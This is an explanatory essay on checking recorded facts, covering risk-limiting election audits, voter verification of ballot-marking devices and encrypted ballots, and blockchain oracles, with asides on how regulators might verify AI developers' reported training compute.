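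While *T* is below 20, the auditors keep drawing ballots, and they can switch to a full hand count at any time. Lindeman and Stark's version switches automatically when *T* falls below a low threshold (0.011 in their example). The full count then replaces the machine's result. If the machine's result is wrong, the risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct it. Lindeman and Stark warn that people often misread the limit as the chance that the final result is wrong.

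### Matching each ballot to its electronic record

If the machine has kept a record of how it read each ballot, auditors can do a much quicker *comparison* audit. They pull ballots at random, read each one and compare their reading with the machine's. In the 55–45 contest, with every ballot valid, the margin is 10% of the ballots. Reading one of the loser's votes as the winner's changes the margin by two votes, so the machine must have misread at least 5% of the ballots to name the wrong winner. If it did name the wrong winner, the chance that *n* random ballots would all match is at most 0.95^*n*, which falls below 5% at 59 ballots.

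Lindeman and Stark's rule allows for a few mistakes. With a 10% risk limit and no mismatches, auditors can stop once the number of ballots they have checked reaches 4.8 divided by the margin. With a 5% limit, the number is 6.2 divided by the margin, or 62 ballots when the margin is 10%. Appel and colleagues use 7 instead of 6.2, which gives 70 ballots. The comparison audit therefore checks roughly a tenth as many ballots as the ballot-polling audit.

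Applying both rules to other two-candidate contests, with a 5% risk limit and a correct reported result, gives these approximate figures:

| Winner's share | Margin | Ballots expected in a polling audit | Ballots needed in a comparison audit with no mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 150 | 31 |
| 55% | 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 52% | 4% | 3,750 | 156 |
| 50.5% | 1% | 60,000 | 623 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ballots that a polling audit must check, but only doubles the number for a comparison audit. With a 10% margin, 45% of the ballots should show a vote for the loser, so finding one in a polling audit is expected. In a comparison audit, a ballot that contradicts its machine record is strong evidence of a problem. At the same margin, each ballot that shows a vote for the loser but was recorded for the winner adds about 70 ballots to the sample. The total number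 of ballots cast hardly affects the sample size in either method.

Colorado runs comparison audits in most of its counties and set a stricter risk limit of 3% for November 2025, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Risk-limit Set for the 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Elsewhere, the machines may not provide a record of each ballot. A newer method can use totals for groups of ballots instead. Stark (2023) calculates that this method would have needed about 1,300 ballot cards for Georgia's 2022 audit, which tabulated more than 231,000.

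Merced County avoided this problem in 2011 by scanning all 7,120 ballots. A doctoral student wrote separate software to read the images, and the organisers posted the readings on a website before the audit began. The student's totals differed slightly from the official ones but gave the same winners. The auditors then compared 198 paper ballots with the posted readings, and all matched. These matches were enough to confirm the official winners at a 10% risk limit, even though the closer contest had a margin of only 2.7%.

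### What the audit takes on trust

*Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) calls the paper votes the "ground truth" for a contest. It assumes that every voter could check the paper and correct any errors before casting it. The audit also needs the ballots to have stayed intact since then. If someone has replaced or removed enough of them, a flawless audit can confirm the wrong winner or overturn a correct machine count.

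Officials therefore need a *compliance audit*, which checks whether they kept the ballots safe. Jamroga and colleagues suggest comparing the seal on each ballot box with a photograph of it taken at the polling place, and comparing the number of ballots inside with the number of signatures in the poll book, where voters sign in. The second check also tests completeness, since the poll book shows how many ballots there should be. AI regulators have no equivalent list of the training runs a developer should have reported.

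Benaloh and colleagues put the burden of proof on election officials. An election fails the compliance audit without strong evidence that officials followed the procedures, even if nothing suggests that they broke them, and the remedy is a new election. Lindeman and Stark say that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. In 2017, Bernhard and colleagues found that no US state had adequate laws for keeping paper ballots intact and providing evidence that they were intact.

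### When a computer prints the ballot

Secure storage doesn't help if the paper ballot was wrong from the start. A *ballot-marking device* is a touchscreen computer that prints a paper ballot, which the voter can read before putting it into a scanner. These devices help many people with disabilities vote privately, and some US states and counties have bought them for all voters. But faulty or hacked software could show one candidate on the screen and print another. The paper is then an independent check on the machine only if the voter reads it and objects.

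Rivest and Wack nevertheless counted systems with such devices as strongly software-independent. In the 2008 version, Rivest stated the assumption that enough voters would notice misprints. He wrote that voters might need more education if this turned out to be false.

Appel and colleagues disagree, and voter carelessness is only part of their argument. Suppose a hacked device changes 5% of the votes, 10% of voters check their ballots carefully, and half of those notice an error. Then 0.25% of voters, or one in 400, will ask for a new ballot, and the hack will still shift the margin by 9.5 percentage points. (Appel and colleagues say 9.75, but each corrected vote restores two votes of the margin.) The voters who ask for a new ballot can't prove that the device changed their votes, because nobody else saw, or should have seen, what they touched on the screen.

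Officials can't do much with these complaints either. If they agreed to cancel any election in which one voter in 400 complained, a small group of liars could cancel elections at will. If they investigate, they may find malicious software, but finding none doesn't prove there was none. Even if they are sure the devices altered votes, they can't work out who won.

Appel and colleagues therefore want more than software independence. They say a voting system should be *contestable*, meaning that a software fault that changes the outcome can always produce evidence the public can see, not just a voter's word. It should also be *defensible*, meaning that officials can publicly prove that a correct outcome is correct. They conclude that hand-marked paper ballots, with secure storage and audits, are the only practical technology that meets both tests, and that anyone able to mark a ballot with a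 pen should do so. Some systems that encrypt votes offer voters another way to test the machine, which the next section explains.

### Do voters notice a wrong printout?

In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Rivest's assumption. They set up mock polling places in two Ann Arbor libraries in 2019 and recruited 241 people to vote in 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot. Participants believed they were testing the usability of a new kind of machine. The researchers had modified real voting machines to work as ballot-marking devices that always showed voters' choices correctly on the screen but changed one race on every printed ballot.

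Ninety-one of the participants received no special encouragement to check. An observer saw 40% of them look at the printout for at least two seconds. Only six (6.6%) told a poll worker that something was wrong, and 7.8% correctly identified the change in an exit survey. Participants in a mock election have less at stake than real voters, and this group was better educated than the average American voter. But Appel and colleagues cite observations from a real polling place in Tennessee in 2018, where half the voters didn't look at their printed ballots. The others spent an average of four seconds on ballots with eighteen or more choices.

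Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) ran a mock election with 108 participants and concluded that most voters can detect changes to their printed ballots but most don't check. Poor eyesight or memory doesn't seem to be the main reason voters miss changes. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, by Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which participants had to compare their printouts with the list of candidates they had used to vote. They made four errors in 1,440 contests. Some voters may not realise that the printout matters. The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* found that people used to marking ballots by hand sometimes mistook the printout for a receipt.

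These findings suggest that polling places could solve much of the problem by prompting voters. The Michigan team tried several prompts. A sign above the scanner and an instruction at check-in made no difference, with two out of 30 people reporting the error in each case. Reminders from a poll worker after the ballot had printed raised the average to 14%. The reporting rate was highest, at 86% (18 out of 21), when voters had a written list of candidates to vote for and a poll worker asked, "Have you carefully reviewed each selection on your printed ballot?" Among voters who had the same list but heard a milder reminder that the paper was the official record, five out of 13 reported the error.

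The 86% figure comes from a small group and an artificial task. Participants were told to vote from a list the researchers had generated at random, so they had a reason to check unfamiliar names against it. Real voters would have to write or bring their own lists, and many probably wouldn't. Bernhard and colleagues recommend lists and spoken reminders, but consider hand-marked ballots the safest choice until someone shows that voters check printouts effectively in real elections.

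They also calculated how many complaints officials would receive if a hack changed just enough votes to overturn a contest with a reported margin of 0.5%. Fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain if voters caught 6.6% of the misprints, and about one in 67 would if they caught 86%. If officials required complaints from 1% of voters before taking a step as drastic as rerunning the election, voters would have to catch 80% of the misprints. If complaints from 0.1% were enough to start an investigation, voters would have to catch 29%, twice the rate that spoken reminders achieved on their own.

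So prompting could make a large attack hard to miss, but it doesn't fully answer Appel and colleagues. Many complaints may persuade officials that something is wrong, but officials can't use them to work out how the voters who missed the error meant to vote.

Reserving the devices for voters who need them helps more. In Maryland, where most people mark ballots by hand, 1.8% of voters used the devices. An attacker would have to change a much larger share of those few ballots. In the same close contest, 1% of device users would then complain if voters caught only 6.7% of the misprints. If the share of voters using the devices is less than half the winning margin, misprinted ballots can't change the outcome.

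## How voters test a machine that encrypts their vote

Voters who mark paper ballots have to trust officials to keep those ballots safe until the audit. An *end-to-end verifiable* voting system lets voters follow their own votes into the published result without revealing how they voted. As Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues explain in *End-to-end verifiability* (2014), such a system makes three separate promises:

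- *Cast as intended*: the encrypted vote contains the choice the voter made.
- *Recorded as cast*: the public list of votes includes that encrypted vote, unchanged.
- *Counted as recorded*: the announced total is correct for the votes on the list.

### Publishing encrypted votes

The simplest way to make an election checkable would be to publish every voter's name and vote. Anyone could then add up the votes, but the ballot would no longer be secret. End-to-end verifiable systems therefore encrypt each vote and post it on a public *bulletin board*, a list that everyone can read and nobody can alter without being detected. A tamper-evident log with witnesses could serve as this board. Voters take home a receipt that shows their encrypted vote, or its hash, and look for it on the board. Officials can also publish the names of everyone who voted, so that outsiders can check for invented voters.

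To count the votes without reading them, many systems use a form of encryption that allows addition. Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues, in *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting*, describe how this works in Helios, a web-based voting system first released in 2008. Officials pick a number *g* and a secret key *x*, and publish *g* and *h* = *g*^*x*. (The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which stops outsiders from working back from *h* to *x*.) For each candidate, a vote *m* is 1 or 0. The voter's computer picks a random number *r* and produces a pair of numbers:

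```
encrypted vote:               ( g^r ,        g^m · h^r )
two votes multiplied:         ( g^(r1+r2) ,  g^(m1+m2) · h^(r1+r2) )
```

The second line has the same form as the first, so it is an encryption of *m1* + *m2*. Anyone can multiply all the encrypted votes on the board and get an encryption of the candidate's total. Several trustees, each holding part of the key, then decrypt only that total and publish a proof that they decrypted it correctly. Every vote also carries a proof that *m* is 0 or 1, because a voter could otherwise encrypt 1,000 or −50. Other systems shuffle the encrypted votes, prove that the shuffle changed none of them, and decrypt them one by one.

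The bulletin board and these proofs establish that votes are "recorded as cast" and "counted as recorded", but not that they are "cast as intended". In a published letter, Kiniry and Rivest point out that such a proof shows that a result is correct for the given inputs, and that people must agree on the inputs first. If a voter touches A and the machine encrypts a vote for B, the voter will find that encrypted vote on the board, and the total will correctly include it. This is the accuracy problem again, and it is harder to notice than a misprinted ballot because nobody can read an encrypted vote by looking at it.

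### The Benaloh challenge

The cryptographer Josh Benaloh proposed a way to test the machine in *Simple Verifiable Elections* (2006) and worked out the details in *Ballot Casting Assurance via Voter-Initiated Poll Station Auditing* (2007). At a polling station it goes like this:

1. The voter chooses candidates on the screen.
2. The machine encrypts the choices and prints the encrypted ballot, or its hash, on a receipt that the voter can't see yet.
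3. The machine asks whether to cast this ballot.
4. If the voter says yes, the machine signs the encrypted ballot. The voter hands it in and keeps the receipt.
5. If the voter says no, the machine *opens* the ballot by printing the choices it encrypted and the random number it used. The voter discards this ballot and starts again.

To check an opened ballot, the voter (or any person or program the voter trusts) encrypts the printed choices again with the printed random number. The result should equal the encrypted ballot that the machine had already printed. In the scheme above, *g*^*r* allows only one value of *r*, and the other half of the pair then allows only one value of *m*. So if the voter chose A but the machine encrypted a vote for B, the machine cannot open it as a vote for A. It must either print "B", which the voter can see is wrong, or print numbers that don't match.

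The machine must print before it asks whether the voter wants to cast the ballot. Otherwise, it could encrypt honestly for every voter who wanted to check and cheat all the others. It also must not be able to identify voters, because it could then safely alter the ballots of those who never check. Benaloh considers whether a poll worker could pass this information to the machine by handing out specially coded cards. He thinks this would take too many accomplices to swing a large election, and anyone who got hold of such a card could use it to demonstrate the fraud.

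Voters must discard opened ballots because an opened ballot proves how its owner voted, which would let people sell their votes. Hiding the receipt until the voter decides whether to cast or open the ballot also protects against coercion. If voters could see the encrypted ballot first, someone could order them to vote for B, cast the ballot if its number was odd, and open it if the number was even. According to Benaloh, a voter who disobeyed would have at least a one-in-four chance of being caught.

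### How many altered ballots escape

Suppose voters challenge each ballot with probability *c*, independently of one another, and the machine can't predict which. An altered ballot goes unchallenged with probability 1 − *c*, so if the machine alters *k* ballots, the chance that none is challenged is (1 − *c*)^*k*. With *c* = 0.02 and *k* = 200, this is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%.

| Altered ballots | Chance that all escape if voters challenge 1% | Chance that all escape if voters challenge 2% |
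|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.004% |

The total number of voters doesn't appear in the formula. In a national election, 200 altered votes would hardly ever matter, so a few challenges in every hundred ballots give strong protection. But in a town where the winner leads by 49 votes, a machine could change the outcome by altering only 25 ballots, probably without being detected. Voters don't have to make all the challenges themselves, because Benaloh's procedure also allows observers and officials to prepare ballots and challenge them at any polling station throughout the day.

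### Can voters carry out the check?

The formula counts a challenge only if the voter completes it correctly, and early versions of Helios made that difficult. Voters had to write down a code of 43 characters, copy a block of data into another website and compare the codes. *What Did I Really Vote For?* (Marky, Kulyk and colleagues, 2018) cites one experiment in which two of 20 participants managed to verify a vote with Helios, and another in which 43% did. In a third study, participants didn't realise that they needed to verify anything. *From Error to Error* (Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues) reports that people who tried Helios and two other end-to-end verifiable systems failed to cast a vote 42% of the time, and failed to verify one 53% of the time.

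Better design seems to help voters verify their votes. Marky and colleagues asked 95 young Germans, nearly all aged about 18, to cast and verify a vote in a mock parliamentary election. With the original Helios method, 19 out of 31 succeeded (61%), and they took 131 seconds on average. A version that transferred the data automatically took 47 seconds, and one in which voters scanned codes with a smartphone took 61 seconds. In both of these, 26 out of 32 succeeded (81%), although the groups were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the improvement. Eight of the 31 people using the original method said they had verified their vote when screen recordings showed that they hadn't. Many participants also found it odd that they had to discard the vote they had checked and cast an unchecked one.

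These figures are probably too optimistic for real elections, because the researchers had told everyone to verify. The experiment's software also never altered a vote, so Marky and colleagues couldn't find out whether people would notice a wrong result. If voters challenge 2% of ballots but complete only 43% of those checks, the effective *c* is 0.0086, and a machine that alters 200 ballots has about an 18% chance of going undetected, instead of 1.8%. If they complete only one in ten, the chance is about two in three.

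The method can still work if few voters test the machine, because even a modest number of competent checks would expose a large fraud. Officials could also have trained observers run checks, provided that the machine couldn't distinguish them from ordinary voters.

### When a voter says the machine cheated

Suppose a voter touches A, challenges the ballot and reads "B" on the receipt. The machine encrypted a vote for B and opened it correctly, so all the numbers match. Only the voter knows they touched A, so officials are in much the same position as when voters complain about a misprinted paper ballot.

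Disputes over whether a vote reached the bulletin board are easier to settle. When the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium elected its president with Helios in 2009, the server gave voters digitally signed documents that they could show to the election commission if their registration or vote went missing. Almost 4,000 people voted in each round, and the leader missed winning the first round by two votes. Adida and colleagues concluded that complaints were easier to handle because both sides could produce evidence, although they had heard fears that checkable elections would attract many more complaints.

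A signature can't show what a voter touched on the screen, however. In 2017, Bernhard and colleagues listed as an open problem whether a voting system could provide independently verifiable evidence that it had cast a ballot incorrectly. As a partial remedy, Benaloh and colleagues suggest testing randomly chosen machines in public with dummy votes during the election. Dummy votes don't need to be secret, so witnesses can film what the testers touch. If a test shows that a machine recorded a vote incorrectly, officials have public evidence rather than one person's word, but that evidence doesn't show how to correct earlier votes. Such tests also reveal little when people vote on their own phones, because each test covers only one phone rather than a machine that hundreds of voters share.

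### Voting on a blockchain

Some companies have proposed letting people vote by phone and storing the votes on a *blockchain*, a tamper-evident log that many computers maintain together so that no single operator controls it. Park, Specter and colleagues (2020) argue in *Going from Bad to Worse* that this protects the wrong part of the process. At most, they say, a blockchain could serve as the bulletin board, and an ordinary database would do that more simply and reliably. If malicious software on the phone changes a vote for A into a vote for B before sending it, the blockchain will preserve the vote for B.

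They illustrate this with a simple design in which the authorities send each registered voter one digital coin, which the voter sends to their preferred candidate. Everyone can count the coins, but they can also see who voted for whom. An attacker could flood the network with transactions shortly before the deadline so that real votes arrive too late. Anyone who stole a voter's private key could vote in that person's place. More cryptography could hide the votes from the public, but it wouldn't stop a vote buyer from watching someone vote or repair an infected phone.

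The biggest danger is scale, because a single flaw in phone software could affect millions of votes, whereas an attacker who wants to destroy postal ballots has to get hold of them physically in many places. In 2012, a previously unknown flaw in Android cost about $60,000 to buy. Park and colleagues assume that turning one into a working attack on an election might cost $6 million. By comparison, one candidate's campaign in the 2016 US presidential election spent about $768 million.

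In 2018, West Virginia let military voters overseas use Voatz, a blockchain-based phone app. Researchers later found flaws that would have let attackers change or block ballots on a large scale without voters or officials noticing.

Adding end-to-end verifiability would improve on a blockchain alone, because voters could at least catch an infected phone. But Park and colleagues still consider any purely electronic system unsuitable for political elections in the foreseeable future. The 21 computer scientists who signed Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026) agree, including four of the six people who wrote *End-to-end verifiability*. The signers expect few voters to run the check and see no workable way to settle the complaints of those who do.

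### The case for online voting with checks

People who favour online voting reply that it already exists, often without any checks. Kiniry and Zimmerman, in *An open engine for checking ballots*, note that Estonia has held binding internet votes since 2005, and that some American military and overseas voters return their ballots by email or fax. Online voting can help people who can't reach a polling place and can't rely on the post. Kiniry and Zimmerman developed VoteSecure, open-source software that companies can build into online voting systems instead of inventing their own cryptography.

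VoteSecure lets voters check an encrypted ballot on a second device and then cast that same ballot, which the Benaloh challenge does not allow. This removes the step that confused the German participants, and the check exposes fraud by an infected phone unless the second device is infected too. But the 21 scientists object that voters could also use the check to prove how they voted, and so sell their votes in large numbers. Kiniry and Zimmerman acknowledge that the protection depends on voters choosing to check, and they leave the handling of failed checks to whoever builds the complete system. The developers have since corrected three flaws that outside researchers found in the first releases. No public election has used the software.

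The campaigner Bradley Tusk, whose foundation paid for VoteSecure, argues that critics expect phone voting to be perfect when no existing method is, since ballots get lost in the post and things go wrong at polling places. He also says that each city or state can choose its own way to settle disputes. Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025) answers that there is no known way to settle them. It adds that people can usually notice and measure lost ballots, while an attacker could change votes invisibly from a single remote location.

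Tusk's comparison seems fair for voters who now send their ballots by email, since they would gain a check they don't have. It is a much weaker reason to move other voters from paper to phones, because those voters would give up a record that officials can recount by hand.

### Knowing the right answer

The Benaloh challenge can catch a machine that encrypts the wrong vote because the voter already knows the true input, and because the machine has to commit to its encrypted ballot before the voter reveals whether they will check it. A regulator could also make an AI developer commit to its training records before learning whether they will be checked, but inspectors, unlike the voter, don't already know what the records should contain. They would have to find out, for example by rerunning randomly chosen parts of the training.

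## How blockchain oracles try to bring in true facts

Unlike voters, who know which candidate they chose, most people who rely on a shared record never saw the events it describes. For over a decade, this has troubled people who build financial programs on blockchains, because those programs pay out money according to whatever the record contains. They call a service that brings outside facts into a blockchain an *oracle*. Oracles work fairly well for facts that many people can look up, such as exchange rates and sports results, but much less well for facts that only one company can see.

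### Whether the shipment arrived

A *smart contract* is a program that sits on a blockchain. A buyer and a seller might use one to hold the payment for a crate of wine until the wine arrives. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report from the US standards institute NIST, explains why the program can't look up the delivery on the courier's website. Many computers run the program and must all get the same result, but a web page may change before the next computer loads it. So somebody has to write "delivered" into the blockchain, and all the computers then work from that entry.

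The computers in a blockchain network can agree that somebody wrote "delivered", but as Yaga and colleagues point out, they may have no way to check whether the entry is true. Sensors can be faulty, and people can lie or make mistakes. When someone buys a physical item with cryptocurrency, the network alone cannot determine whether the seller shipped it. Yaga and colleagues add that digital systems in general have this problem, so it would affect a log of AI companies' reports just as much.

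The problem is worse when the company that writes the entries also controls the facts behind them. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications* (Caldarelli, 2022) describes a dairy cooperative in northern Italy that began a blockchain project in 2018 to help customers recognise counterfeits of its cheese. Customers could scan a code on the product to read where it came from. The cooperative held all the data about its own products, and Caldarelli thought it improbable that a company would voluntarily upload anything that damaged its image. The project therefore recorded only products whose origin had been certified by an established outside body over which the cooperative had no authority. Customers still had to trust the certifier, but they no longer had to trust the seller. Caldarelli notes that a certifier created specially for the project would have been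 less credible.

### Proving which website supplied a fact

Many oracles copy facts from websites, so their users need to know that the website really showed the fact. A screenshot is easy to fake. The encryption that protects web pages proves where a page came from, but only to the person browsing. When a browser opens a secure connection, it agrees on secret keys with the website, and every message carries a tag computed from the message and a key. The person browsing can trust that a message with a valid tag came from the website, because nobody else has the key. But that person could also use the key to compute a valid tag for an invented message, and show both to a third party.

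An oracle called Town Crier deals with this using trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner cannot tamper with it. The sealed part fetches the page and signs what it received. Users then have to trust both the website and the hardware, which the next section covers. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers have found attacks on such hardware, and that one broken chip could leak a user's passwords.

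Their own design, DECO, needs no special hardware and no help from the website. It works in three steps:

1. The user and a *verifier* act together as the browser. Each holds one share of the key for the tags, while the website gets the whole key, as it would in any other connection.
2. The user requests the page, and the verifier helps to compute the tag on the request. When the reply arrives, the user sends it to the verifier in encrypted form, which commits the user to it.
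3. The verifier hands over its share of the key. The user can now check the reply, and then either show the verifier part of it or prove a statement about it, such as "the balance is above $1,000", without revealing the rest.

The order matters for the same reason as in the Benaloh challenge. The user gets the whole key, and could forge a reply with it, only when it is too late to replace the real one. In one test over an ordinary internet connection, the first two steps took five to six seconds, and generating a proof took another three to thirteen.

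DECO therefore proves that a particular website served particular data, but not that the data was correct. Zhang and colleagues assume that the website is honest and treat its reply as the ground truth. They also give an example of a genuine quotation that misleads. Bob has less than $1,000 in the bank, but he sends customer service a message containing a line that gives his balance as $5,000. He then opens his pending messages on the bank's website and correctly proves that the line came from there. DECO can block this trick by making Bob prove where on the page the line appears, but it can't correct an error in the bank's own records.

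Anyone who reads the result on a blockchain also has to trust the verifier, because a smart contract can't take part in the exchange itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking several independent verifiers and requiring a majority to agree.

Caldarelli (2025) argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that a proof of origin can show that nobody altered data on the way, but not that the data was truthful. Caldarelli therefore disagrees with *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020), which says that Provable, a service that attaches such proofs to web data, "elegantly solves the oracle problem". Caldarelli seems right, though proof of origin is sometimes all that people need. For example, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signs the academic records it puts on the Bitcoin blockchain. A forger can upload a fake MIT certificate but can't sign it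 as MIT, and few people worry that MIT itself would issue certificates to people who didn't graduate.

An AI developer reporting its own training compute has a much stronger motive to misreport the figure. If the hypothetical lab whose run used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used DECO to prove that its own website shows 8.4 × 10^24, a regulator would learn no more than from the lab's signature. A proof of what the power company's customer website shows would be far more useful, since the lab can't edit that page. The lab could also produce this proof without the power company having to do anything. But the lab would choose which account to show, so it could prove the electricity bill for one data centre and never mention another.

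### Asking several reporters

An oracle can also combine several reporters' answers to the same question. Beniiche describes how this works in Chainlink, a large oracle network. A customer states how many reporters it wants, and reporters bid for the job, each putting down a deposit that it will lose if it misbehaves. The chosen reporters look up the answer separately. A smart contract then combines their answers and updates a record of each reporter's performance, which future customers can consult. For a yes-or-no question, the contract might require five out of seven reporters to agree.

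For a number such as a price, a good way to combine the answers is to take the *median*, the middle one when they stand in order of size. Suppose seven reporters give the price of a token in dollars. Four are honest but looked at slightly different moments, and three are lying:

```
honest answers:         100   101   102   104
lies:                   500   500   500

in order of size:       100   101   102  [104]  500   500   500
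```

The median is 104, which an honest reporter gave. The average would have been 272. If the three liars had said 1 instead of 500, the median would have been 100, also an honest answer. Whatever numbers the three choose, the median stays within the range of the honest answers. Four of the seven answers are always at or below the median, and at most three of those are lies, so at least one honest answer is at or below it. By the same reasoning, at least one honest answer is at or above it. A fourth liar would break this guarantee, because four reporters who all said 500 would make the median 500.

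So the median protects against a minority of liars without anyone having to identify them. Users no longer need to trust any particular reporter, but they do have to trust that most reporters are honest. Beniiche says that such systems distribute trust among many participants rather than eliminate it. The reporters might agree on a false answer in advance, and if they are anonymous, they might not be different people. Caldarelli gives the example of Orisi, an early Bitcoin oracle that used multiple reporters so that no one reporter could manipulate the data, although one person could have posed as several of them.

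Honest reporters can all be wrong if they rely on the same source. If all seven read the price from one small exchange, the median is that exchange's price, and anyone who can move it can move all seven answers. Suppose an attacker owns a million units of a rarely traded token that normally sells for $1. By buying more, the attacker pushes the exchange's price to $10 for a few minutes. The seven reporters truthfully report $10, so a lending program that uses their median values the attacker's million tokens at $10 million and lends $5 million against them. The price then collapses, and the attacker keeps the $5 million.

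The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that hackers stole $386.2 million in 2022 through 41 attacks that manipulated oracles, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Daily Hodl (2023). The average was about $9.4 million per attack, although one attack, on the exchange Mango Markets, accounted for $100 million. The attackers often funded the first step with *flash loans*, which let people borrow a large sum for a moment without putting up any security.

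One defence is to average the price over time. If the token trades at $1 for 59 minutes and at $10 for one minute, the average for the hour is $1.15, so an attacker has to keep the price high for much longer to move the average much. Caldarelli warns that this doesn't make the answer true, because an unusual price isn't necessarily wrong. If the token's price really had collapsed in the last minute, the average would hide that too.

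For AI reports, shared sources are probably a bigger danger than lying reporters. A regulator could appoint seven independent auditors to work out how much compute a model took. If all seven start from the same internal records, which the lab has consistently falsified, they will all honestly arrive at the lab's figure. They would provide better evidence if one read the electricity meter, another counted the chips and a third examined the cloud provider's bills.

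### Paying people to challenge a false answer

Some oracles accept an answer from one person and pay others to object if it is wrong. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015) describes a platform where people bet on future events. Whoever sets up a bet names a source for the result, such as the BBC's website, and a person to report it. The reporter puts down a stake in Augur's token, Reputation. Token holders then have seven days to challenge the answer by staking tokens on a different one, and can pool their tokens to do so.

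Each successful challenge changes the provisional answer, and anyone who disagrees can challenge again. The stake that a challenge needs is twice the total already staked on all answers, minus three times the amount already staked on the challenger's answer. If the reporter says "yes" and stakes 10 tokens, the dispute could go like this:

| Step | Tokens added | Total on "yes" | Total on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
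| The reporter answers "yes" | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Challengers back "no" | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Challengers back "yes" | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Challengers back "no" | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Challengers back "yes" | 120 | 160 | 80 |

After every successful challenge, the leading answer has twice as many tokens staked on it as the other answer. If nobody challenges it again, its supporters share the losers' tokens and make a 50% profit. The stakes soon double with each round, so defending a false answer quickly becomes expensive.

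If a single challenge uses more than 2.5% of all Reputation tokens, Augur splits into separate versions, one for each possible answer. Token holders can move their tokens to any one of them, but can't move them back. The version that attracts the most tokens within a set period, at most 60 days, settles the bet. Peterson and colleagues expect tokens in a false version to become worthless, because nobody would want to bet on a platform whose reporters had lied. A split also holds up every other unsettled bet, so they hope the threat of one will be enough to keep reporters honest.

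*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a quicker system, UMA, which settles bets on Polymarket, a betting platform with over $33 billion in trades in 2025. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. If nobody objects within a waiting period of two hours to two days, the answer stands. If someone objects, holders of UMA's token vote, which takes another two to four days. They commit to their votes before revealing them, so they can't copy one another. There is no answer key, so the majority's answer counts as correct, and those who voted against it lose tokens.

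People object to only about 1.5% of the answers proposed on UMA. This keeps the system fast and cheap, but it doesn't show that the other 98.5% are right, only that nobody thought it worth risking money to challenge them. Users of both systems have to trust that somebody was watching and that the token holders would have judged a dispute fairly.

### When does honesty pay?

Suppose that lying would bring a reporter a gain *G*, that the reporter has put down a bond *B*, and that there is a probability *p* that someone challenges the lie and the judges agree. Lying loses money on average if:

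```
p × B  >  G
```

If the gain is $4 million and the bond is $10 million, *p* has to be above 40%. If *p* is only 1%, the bond has to be above $400 million. If *p* is zero, no bond is large enough. (This assumes that the liar keeps the gain even after losing the dispute. If the liar has to give it up, the condition becomes *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *G*, and a *p* of about 29% is enough in the first example.)

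The judges also need a reason to be honest, since a large token holder who has bet on the outcome may want to vote for the wrong answer. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) gives the general rule that corrupting an oracle should cost more than it could earn. Peterson and colleagues calculate what this requires for Augur. To win a split, an attacker must move more tokens to the false version than honest holders move to the true one. If honest holders move at least a fifth of all tokens, the attacker sacrifices at least a fifth of the tokens' total value. The most the attacker can win is all the money in Augur's unsettled bets, plus any side bets that other people have tied to Augur's answers. Peterson and colleagues assume that the side bets are worth at most half as much as the bets on Augur itself, which limits the gain to 1.5 times the money in Augur's bets.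 The tokens therefore have to be worth at least 7.5 times that money, or $75 million if there is $10 million in unsettled bets.

The assumption about side bets is the weak point. People can make these bets anywhere, so nobody can add them up, and Peterson and colleagues admit that one can never be certain the oracle is secure. A regulator setting a bond for an AI developer would face a similar difficulty. The value of a false compute figure to the developer depends on the rules it lets the developer avoid, the customers it attracts and its effect on the share price, and outsiders can only guess at these.

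### Can AI systems judge the answers?

Human judges are slow. Kalshi, a regulated American betting exchange, has its own staff settle its bets, which is reliable but takes a lot of work. Kota tested whether AI models could do some of this work, using 1,189 yes-or-no questions that Kalshi had already settled. Three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, answered each question using the same extracts from up to ten web pages, none published more than a day after the bet was settled. The models either voted separately or read one another's arguments and could then change their answers.

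Each model agreed with Kalshi on 81% to 82% of the questions. A separate vote that gave more weight to confident models raised agreement to 83.4%, about 12 questions more than the best single model. The small gain illustrates the danger of shared sources. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was wrong on the same question 77% of the time.

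When the models debated, agreement with Kalshi fell to 76%. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading the others, but the detailed figures don't support this explanation very well. The models changed only 88 answers during the debates, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of two, yet the debating system got about 80 fewer questions right than a simple majority vote. Even when all three models agreed before the debate, they were right only 80% of the time, compared with 88% when they agreed in the majority-vote system, so something had probably gone wrong before they read one another's arguments.

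Results also varied widely by subject. The weighted vote matched Kalshi on 93% of sports questions and 91% of election questions, but on only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of company questions. The last figure is rough because there were only 50 company questions, but it is still poor, since always answering "no" would have been right for 59% of all questions in the set.

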